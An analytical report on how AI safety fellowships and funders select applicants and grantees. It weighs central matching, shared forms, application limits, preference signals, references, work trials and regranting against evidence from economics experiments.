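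### How much a match could gain

If the number of places stays the same, a match can only fill places that would otherwise be empty, or put people with mentors who suit them better. With the research of one average fellow as the unit, the gain is:

gain = V × q + M × g

V is the number of extra places filled, and q is how much the person filling one achieves compared with an average fellow. M is the number of fellows who move to a different mentor, and g is their average improvement, after subtracting any losses to fellows who moved to make room for them.

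The data from summer 2026 put rough limits on V and M. MATS had 108 acceptances for 120 places, so at most about 12 were open in May, and it could fill most of those from its waiting list. A match also can't fill a place if the mentor thinks nobody available is good enough, which may be why some of the fellowships in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* take fewer people than they have room for.

M is at most roughly 50, because 50 fellows joined a stream they had ranked below first. It is probably far smaller, because someone wanted by only one stream has only one possible place. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, 25 streams ranked 206 names in total, but only 189 different people appeared on any stream's list. At least 17 of the 206 were therefore repeats, and the streams left out of that count must have added more. MATS also found that applicants with higher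 central scores tended to appear on more lists, so the overlap is partly competition for the same strong people. A match can decide which streams get these applicants, but it can't increase their number.

The hardest number to estimate is g. Streams select for different skills. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, one standard deviation more mathematical skill roughly tripled the odds that an interpretability stream would rank an applicant. It made little difference in AI control, where software engineering and soft skills counted for more. Sending a mathematician to the right stream could therefore matter a good deal, but mentors already select for this, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on a central match.

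Other evidence that streams have different tastes is weaker than it looks. The correlation between a stream's ranking and MATS's central score ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, but all except one of the streams ranked 13 people or fewer. Random rankings would have given these correlations a standard deviation of about 0.41, close to the actual 0.42.

The table compares three guesses at the gain from a central match with the gain from ten more places. It assumes that an extra fellow achieves 90% as much as an average one. The low case takes its number of moves from the Army trial, where deferred acceptance cut the share of officers who could form a mutually preferred pair by 3.2 percentage points. Among 120 fellows, that would be about four moves.

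| | Extra places filled | Fellows who move | Improvement for each | Gain, in average fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, low case | 0 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Match, middle case | 2 | 12 | 20% | 4.2 |
| Match, high case | 6 | 50 | 20% | 15.4 |
| Ten more places | 10 | 0 | – | 9.0 |

A central match would be worth more than ten extra places only in the high case, which is hard to believe. That case assumes that every fellow who missed their first choice would move and then do a fifth more research, with no losses to anyone else. In the Army, the algorithm didn't improve officers' performance ratings. The true value seems more likely to fall between the low and middle cases, which would make a match worth less than five extra places.

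A central match could still be good value. Ten places on MATS's summer 2027 terms cost $432,000 in stipends and computing, plus about 240 hours of mentors' time. If running a match costs $100,000 a round, it would produce 4.2 fellows' worth of research for that money in the middle case, but only 0.4 in the low case. Spending the same amount on places would produce about 2.1. A match also needs no extra mentoring, which is an advantage if the field lacks mentors. It therefore matters which case is closer to the truth, and the existing lists could help to settle that cheaply.

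### For and against a match across programmes

A match across programmes would be easier to organise than one might expect from the number of fellowships. Constellation runs Astra, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellows, and handles questions from applicants to OpenAI's fellowship. An agreement between Constellation, MATS and the two companies would cover four of the best-known programmes. Two of these programmes, Astra and MATS, already share mentors such as Tomek Korbak of OpenAI and Gabriel Kulp of RAND, who mentored for both in 2026.

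With a central match, an applicant could rank an Astra mentor first, a MATS stream second and another Astra mentor third. She wouldn't have to answer one programme before hearing from another. People on waiting lists would hear on the same day as everyone else, rather than after other applicants had declined their offers. Smaller programmes might benefit most, because they probably lose more people to MATS and Anthropic than they gain from them, sometimes too late to find a good replacement.

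But the market may be too small to need an algorithm. If only 20 or 30 people in a round hold offers from two programmes, staff at MATS and Constellation could resolve most of those cases with a few days of phone calls. New doctors needed a clearinghouse partly because there were too many applicants and hospitals to do this by phone.

Many programme places also aren't well defined when people apply. In the MATS stream run by Anthropic, fellows get a project and a main mentor only after their trial week. This is a small match, made with better information than anyone has months earlier. LASR admits people before they know which projects will be on offer, which yeedrag considered risky for anyone with a clear research interest. A match across programmes could assign people to groups of mentors rather than individual mentors, but it would then have less influence on who works with whom.

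Anthropic would be hard to include in a central match. It accepts applications on a rolling basis, its fellowship lasts four months, and at least for its 2026 cohorts it couldn't sponsor visas. It also uses the fellowship to find staff, so it has good reason to keep control over whom it chooses and when. If Anthropic stayed out and made its offers earlier, people who had also applied to other programmes would again have to decide before they knew the result of the match.

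Another difficulty for a central match is that some mentors already know whom they want. Neel Nanda chooses his fellows through his own training course, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* traces 23 of his trainees who also went through the normal process. MATS's central review passed nine and stopped 14. Streams still ranked eight of the 14 (57%), probably through Nanda's own process, and five of the nine (56%), so the central score made no difference to whether these people got ranked. Nanda had seen them work, and may well have been right to ignore the score. But if many mentors choose people this way, they will settle a lot of pairings before any algorithm runs. They could also ask applicants to promise to rank them first, as Army units seem to have done.

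A central match wouldn't have to give one body control over who enters the field, since each programme could keep its own tests and submit its own rankings. But programmes sharing a match might be tempted to share a first screening too, to save work. In the earlier example, one of the best applicants had a 26% chance of an offer from a single programme, and a 70% chance of at least one offer from four programmes that made independent mistakes. If a shared screening wrongly rejected that applicant, they would have no chance at any of the four.

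A central match would also carry a legal risk, because the law that Congress passed in 2004 protects only the matching of medical residents. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for researchers, so an agreement that each applicant will get an offer from only one of them could lead to an antitrust suit like the one the doctors brought.

On balance, a match within a large programme makes sense, and MATS already runs one. The case for a single match across several programmes depends on how many people hold more than one offer, and no programme has published that number.

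### A pilot

The easiest way to start would be for MATS and Constellation to compare their offers from past rounds. They already share coding scores and references for people who apply to both Astra and MATS, so with applicants' consent they could count how many had offers from both. They could also find out where MATS's 18 missing fellows went. If only two or three of the 18 had chosen another fellowship, there would be little reason to pursue a central match.

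MATS could also run deferred acceptance on the lists it collected for summer 2026, without changing anyone's place, and count how many fellows the algorithm moved and how many applicants and streams would have preferred each other to their actual matches. If the algorithm moved fewer than five of the 120 fellows, the low case in the table would look about right. This would show whether hand-made assignments leave much to improve, but it wouldn't measure the gain from joining programmes together, because the lists come from a single programme.

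If both checks looked promising, Astra and MATS could try a joint match for an autumn cohort, when their dates are close. National Matching Services' *How It Works* describes the company's matches, in which a programme can offer several tracks and submits a separate ranking for each. Each MATS stream or Astra mentor could be a track. Applicants would rank the tracks after their interviews, as ELLIS students did, and everyone would get their result on the same day. Mentors who had already settled on someone could declare it beforehand and take that place out of the match. This would make private agreements visible and stop them from distorting the other rankings.

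For a fair comparison, the programmes could draw lots to decide which research areas use the match and which keep the usual offer process. One round would still be too small to show whether fellows did better research. Mentors' ratings vary by roughly 1.1 points between fellows, so comparing 60 fellows with another 60 could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.6 points or more. Average ratings have differed by less than 0.4 points across the last four rated cohorts.

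The pilot should therefore concentrate on outcomes that show up quickly:

- places still empty on the first day
- days between the first offer and the last acceptance
- the share of offers that people decline, which was about 14% at MATS in summer 2026
- pairs of applicants and mentors who would both rather have each other
- fellows who change mentors during the programme
- applicants who say afterwards, in an anonymous survey, that they didn't rank their true favourite first

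Empty places and mutually preferred pairs matter most, because a match can add research only by filling more places or by pairing people and places better. If the match cut refusals from 14% to 5% but left the same places filled by similar people, it would save staff some work and spare applicants some worry. That might justify its cost, but the field would get about as much research as before.

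## Smaller repairs to applications, references and grants

Several smaller changes would let programmes, mentors and funders keep making their own choices. Most deal with the work done before a match, such as filling in forms, reading them and finding out who is good.

### Forms, limits and refusals

A shared form saves applicants from entering the same information repeatedly. It covers what every programme asks for, such as a CV and referees' names, and each programme adds a few questions of its own. Funders did more of this in 2026 than fellowships did. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and emailed the applicants so they could update them. One form also enters a project for both the Epistemics Fund and the general round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

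The best evidence on shared forms comes from American colleges. Brian Knight and Nathan Schiff's *Reducing Frictions in College Admissions* (2022) studied colleges that joined the Common Application, which lets students send one form to many places. These colleges received more applications, and a smaller share of their admitted students enrolled. Students had more choice, but colleges had more to read and found it harder to predict who would come.

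The same could happen with fellowships. Suppose a shared form cuts the time for each application from five hours to two, and people respond by applying to ten programmes instead of four. Each applicant still spends 20 hours, and programmes have two and a half times as many applications to assess.

A limit on applications would prevent this. Applicants to British universities, for example, can normally choose only five courses. John Horton and Shoshana Vasserman tested a gentler version in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* (2021). On an online labour market, they put a soft cap on the number of applicants for some jobs, which employers could lift with one click. Applications fell by 11%, with no visible effect on whether employers hired anyone or how well the match turned out.

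But a strict limit would hurt good applicants who are unlucky. In the earlier example, one of the best applicants had a 70% chance of at least one offer from four programmes. With a limit of two applications, the chance falls to 45%, though less competition and more careful reading would make up some of the difference. Limiting applicants to, say, ten streams within MATS would do less harm than limiting the number of programmes they can apply to.

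Programmes could also refer applicants they narrowly reject to other programmes. In the earlier example of vetting, 3% of unknown applicants suited a job, compared with 20% of those who had passed one test. A second programme that received near misses from the first would start with the better group. Impact Ops, which runs hiring for several AI safety organisations, already lets applicants share their details with others, and at least one person has been invited to apply for jobs as a result. Horizon, which runs a policy careers programme, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and adds them to its talent lists. The investor Halcyon offered fellows on MATS's founding track a project matching thousands of people in its contacts database with the companies it backs.

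Nobody has measured how many applicants find a place through referral. Referral works only if the second programme has room. The best-known fellowships are all full, so the most promising destinations are fellowships that take fewer people than they could. Programmes also have to trust each other's judgement and get applicants' consent.

Rejection letters can achieve some of the same results at almost no cost. A plain refusal from a programme that admits 4% of applicants carries only about 0.06 bits of information (log₂(1/0.96)), because applicants expected it. Suppose the programme also tells applicants whether they were near misses, applied to the wrong track or need much more experience, and these groups make up 10%, 20% and 70% of those rejected. That adds about 1.2 bits on average, roughly 20 times as much as the refusal alone provides.

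What organisations told rejected applicants varied widely in 2026. ML4Good had seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that encouraged overqualified people to apply as teachers. Constellation described what successful applicants had done. MATS gave at least one person who reached the third stage long comments on a work test, many of them written by a language model. Other organisations sent a few generic sentences. Nearly half of the letters from about 20 organisations recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses.

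Better letters may not change what people do. The College Board, which runs the main US admissions test, sent college advice to about 785,000 students in an experiment that Oded Gurantz and colleagues reported in 2021. The advice had almost no effect on where they enrolled. A letter about someone's own application is more personal, so it could have more effect. It could also do harm if programmes call too many people near misses and encourage them to keep applying for years.

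### What AI has done to written applications

A tailored application used to be evidence of ability and interest because it took time to write. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied how language models changed this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from the freelancing site Freelancer.com. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they no longer were.

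Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market and used it to simulate hiring when written applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers on the site had little other information about applicants, so a fellowship that also uses references, tests and interviews should be affected less. However, written answers often determine who gets an interview.

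Writing help isn't always bad for selection. In an earlier experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and Horton, job seekers were 8% more likely to be hired when software corrected their CVs, and employers were no less satisfied with them. Correcting grammar can remove a distraction, especially for people writing in a second language, but inventing an interest in a mentor's research misleads the mentor.

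Lightcone Commons attaches a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, to each application. The score may help with spam, but it doesn't measure research ability, since good and weak researchers alike can write proposals with or without AI. Programmes would do better to rely less on prose and more on evidence AI can't produce for the applicant, such as a former supervisor's opinion or the result of a supervised test.

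### Why a scarce signal works

A preference signal is a token that an applicant gives an employer to show special interest, and each applicant has a small, fixed number of them. Anyone can tell ten mentors that each is their first choice, and a language model can make all ten letters convincing. But an applicant who has only two tokens and gives one to a mentor has just one left for the others.

Suppose each applicant applies to ten mentors. She would accept an offer from either of her two favourites with a probability of 80%, and from any of the others with a probability of 30%. A mentor who knows nothing about her preferences expects a 40% chance that she would accept. If everyone gives their tokens to their favourites, the mentor's estimate becomes:

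| Tokens per applicant | Applicant sent a token | Applicant sent none |
|---|---|---|
| None, or unlimited | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 30% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 30% |

If each applicant has two tokens to send, a mentor with 20 applications would receive about four. If he has time for five interviews and picks applicants at random, on average two of the five would accept an offer. If he instead interviews the four who sent tokens and one other applicant, an average of 3.5 would accept. If each applicant had eight tokens, he would learn very little from receiving one and would mainly notice who hadn't sent one.

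Economists have used such signals in their job market since 2006, when the American Economic Association began letting each new PhD send two. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) estimated from surveys that a signal raised the chance of an interview by about 7 percentage points. Candidates may have sent signals where they already had better chances, so the true effect could be smaller.

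*Propose with a Rose?* (2015), by Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle, reports a cleaner test on a Korean dating site. Participants could attach virtual roses to some of their proposals. Most got two roses, and a randomly chosen fifth got eight. A rose raised the chance of acceptance by about 20%, and people with eight roses had more proposals accepted. The effect came from proposals to people who were less sought after than the sender and might otherwise have doubted that the sender was serious. Staff at a small fellowship have the same doubt about a strong applicant who will probably get into MATS.

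Signalling has had its largest effects in applications to US residency programmes. In the 2020–21 season, applicants in otolaryngology, the treatment of ear, nose and throat diseases, could each signal five programmes. Pletcher and colleagues (2022) found that applicants got interviews at 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others. Applicants also named the programme they would have given a sixth signal, and 23% of those programmes offered them an interview. The 35-point gap between 58% and 23% is the fairer estimate of a signal's effect, because applicants were nearly as interested in the sixth programme as in the first five.

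Otolaryngology later raised the number of signals to 25, and orthopaedic surgery gave applicants 30. With that many, programmes seldom interview anyone who hasn't signalled them, so the signals work more like a limit on applications.

No AI safety fellowship seems to have tried preference signals. In a 2013 theoretical model by Peter Coles, Alexey Kushnir and Niederle, signals increase the number of matches and help workers, but may help or hurt employers. They help most when the two sides are about equal in number. Fellowships get far more applicants than they have places, so signals would be most useful after the first screening, when the numbers are much closer. At MATS in summer 2026, for example, mentors ranked 189 people for about 120 places. Somebody would have to count the tokens across programmes, which MATS and Constellation could do without sharing any other decision.

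### References, tests and trials

Tokens show interest but not ability. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Any employer could then read it, including those who don't know the mentor.

In *The Value of Reference Letters* (2020), Martin Abel, Rulof Burger and Patrizio Piraino report on an experiment in South Africa, where adding a former employer's letter to a job application increased callbacks by 60% and helped firms pick more able applicants. Most AI safety fellows already have a referee, so the gain from a standard reference form would be smaller.

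Ratings on standard forms are also easy to inflate. American medical schools have used one such form for emergency medicine since the 1990s, and early reviews found that supervisors put far too many students in the top categories. Asking mentors to compare fellows with one another would help, but most MATS mentors have only one or two at a time. MATS's ratings also show a halo effect, so four scores on a form may reflect little more than one overall opinion.

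Sharing test results would save more time. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* uses an abstract reasoning assessment to select applicants, and MATS has a reasoning test too. Eliana Carranza and colleagues (2022) tested young job seekers in Johannesburg on several skills and gave some of them certificates to show employers. The employment rate of those with certificates rose by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 31%. Others received results they couldn't easily share and gained less. Employers there knew much less about applicants than a fellowship does, but the experiment shows that a test can be useful outside the organisation that runs it. Programmes could let people retake the test so that one bad day does less damage.

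Some employers in the MATS interviews also proposed four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. If mentors give two hours a week, as they do in a 12-week fellowship, each trial would take eight hours of their time instead of 24, which would allow only three times as many. Others interviewed thought three months was too short to judge a researcher.

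Both groups could be right. Suppose that 60% of the variation in ratings after 12 weeks reflects real differences between people. If the errors average out over time, the figure after four weeks would be about 33%. An employer with time for ten full fellowships could instead run 30 trials, and hire the best five people either way:

| | 10 fellowships of 12 weeks | 30 trials of 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
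| Correlation between rating and ability | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Average ability of the five hired | 0.6 standard deviations above the group's average | 0.8 |

The trials find better people even though each judgement is less reliable. This assumes that the extra 20 candidates are as good as the first ten, and it ignores the research that the longer fellowships would have produced. A month is also a long time for someone with a job, who may have to resign for a one-in-six chance. Paul Sackett and colleagues found in 2022 that work samples correlate with job performance at about 0.33, and structured interviews at 0.42. An employer should probably improve its interviews before asking candidates to do a month-long trial.

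### Borrowed grantmakers and delegated budgets

Funders can do more assessment by hiring people for a single round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done this for years. For 2025, it sent applications to temporary evaluators in a main track and two special tracks, for freedom and fairness, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

Lightcone Commons asks new evaluators for at least 40–50 hours at the start and another 20–30 each round. When it opened its first round in the summer, it had seven confirmed evaluators and expected to distribute about $20 million. If each evaluator spent the minimum of 60 hours, that would be about $48,000 per hour of evaluators' time. A Coefficient grantmaker who moves $30 million in a 1,600-hour year moves about $19,000 an hour. The real difference is smaller, because many evaluators will have spent more than the minimum and Lightcone's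 own staff screen the applications first.

Some of the speed must also come from investigating less. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the small operation funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. Nobody has compared how temporary and permanent grantmakers' choices turned out.

Another problem, described in Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, is that each donor would rather let others pay first. The platform splits the cost of a project in proportion to what each donor is giving in the round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to get $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. If the smaller donor wants it to get $150,000, that donor pays the last $50,000 alone.

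A funder can also delegate by giving someone a budget to spend without further approval, a practice often called regranting. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 such grants by 22 people, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each on average. Many are too small for a large funder to bother with, such as $500 for emergency travel to a conference. In the cycle that ended in mid-2026, the regrantors spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million, so a lack of staff did not keep this money from being spent.

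But more than half of the $2.0 million went to eight projects. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which already had a budget of millions. Regrantors mostly know the same people and organisations as other funders, so delegating to them speeds up grants but doesn't necessarily reach outsiders. The regranting programme has also stayed small. In a 2023 pitch for it, a co-founder of Manifold Markets hoped to move around $10 million by the end of that year.

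Making grants quickly has risks. In November, Young (2026) worried in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field was returning to the loose regranting of 2022. Lightcone Commons lets donors choose how much review a delegated grant needs. It also makes grantors partly answerable to others. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 straight away, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round refills the grantor's budget, so a grantor who backs projects that nobody else wants to fund will run out of money.

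### When funders share their judgements

Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, complains that every funder has to research the same project from scratch, while applicants answer the same questions on slightly different forms. He proposes a public database of projects, with comments and endorsements. To test it, grantmaking.ai held its $1 million round in the summer, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*, the round had three reviewers, and the organisers aimed to decide within about two weeks of the priority deadline. The round received 581 applications, or nearly 200 per reviewer if divided evenly.

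The round also included $100,000 in grant budgets for the people who wrote the best comments. This is an easy way to find new grantmakers, because a funder can read people's judgements before trusting them with money.

Sharing judgements saves a lot of work, but it also means that funders make the same mistakes. Suppose that one assessment takes 40 hours, and approves a good project half the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If n funders each make their own assessment, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance for a single assessment:

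| | Good project gets money | Bad project gets money | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four funders assess separately | 94% | 34% | 160 |
| Four funders rely on one assessment | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| They share two independent assessments, and either is enough | 75% | 19% | 80 |

When four funders share one assessment, half of the good projects get no funding. The applicants may conclude that all four funders disliked their work, when only one person had looked at it. A shared assessment also stops more bad projects, which matters if a bad project can do real harm. Sharing two independent assessments is a reasonable compromise and takes half the work of four.

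Some features of Lightcone Commons make correlated mistakes more likely. Evaluators see the staff's star ratings before they read an application, and in later rounds they will also see earlier evaluators' comments. Documents can be visible to everyone on the platform except applicants, so someone may never learn of a false statement that costs them several grants. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders and evaluators may also show an application to outsiders. But evaluators can keep their notes private, and no funder can block another's grant, so one enthusiastic donor can still fund an application despite a bad review.

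grantmaking.ai makes most of this public, which lets applicants answer criticism. Brooks accepts that public criticism could hurt people and that applicants might start competing for popularity. The team considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another and decided against it for the first round. Hiding them until everyone has scored would cost nothing and would preserve some independence.

Funders can share facts about applicants more safely than opinions, because the next funder may treat an opinion, such as that a founder is hard to work with, as a fact. A project's budget, its other grants and its referees' contact details are the same for every funder, so collecting them once saves everybody time. Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, does this for past grants.

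The same problem is harder with accusations of misconduct. Young said in a comment on his own post that he wanted a way to report misconduct across the field, but didn't know how to avoid a chilling effect. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested a kind of court, so that events and admissions teams could all use its findings. A careful investigation would be fairer than rumour, but a wrong finding would count against someone at every programme and funder at once, so the court would need a right of reply and a way to appeal.

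### Evidence and cost

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of their evidence, nearly all of which comes from outside AI safety. The costs are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preference signals | Randomized experiment, and large effects in residency applications | Very low |
| Shared test results | Randomized experiment on entry-level jobs | Low |
| Standardized references | Experiment on reference letters, though not on a standard form for fellows | Low |
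| Application limits | Experiment with a soft cap | Very low |
| Shared forms | Comparison of colleges before and after joining | Medium |
| Four-week trials | Studies of much shorter work samples | High |
| Delegated budgets and temporary grantmakers | Records of grants, but not of results | Medium, including fees of about 5% at Lightcone Commons |
| Shared funding assessments | First rounds only | Medium |
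| Passing on near misses | A few examples | Low |
| Informative rejection letters | Little effect in a related experiment | Very low |

Preference signals have the best evidence and take almost the least effort, so programmes should try them first. Improving letters takes so little effort that programmes needn't wait for evidence, and better letters would spare people some frustration even if they changed nothing else. A shared form should come with tokens or a limit on applications, because on its own it would probably add to the applications that programmes already struggle to read.
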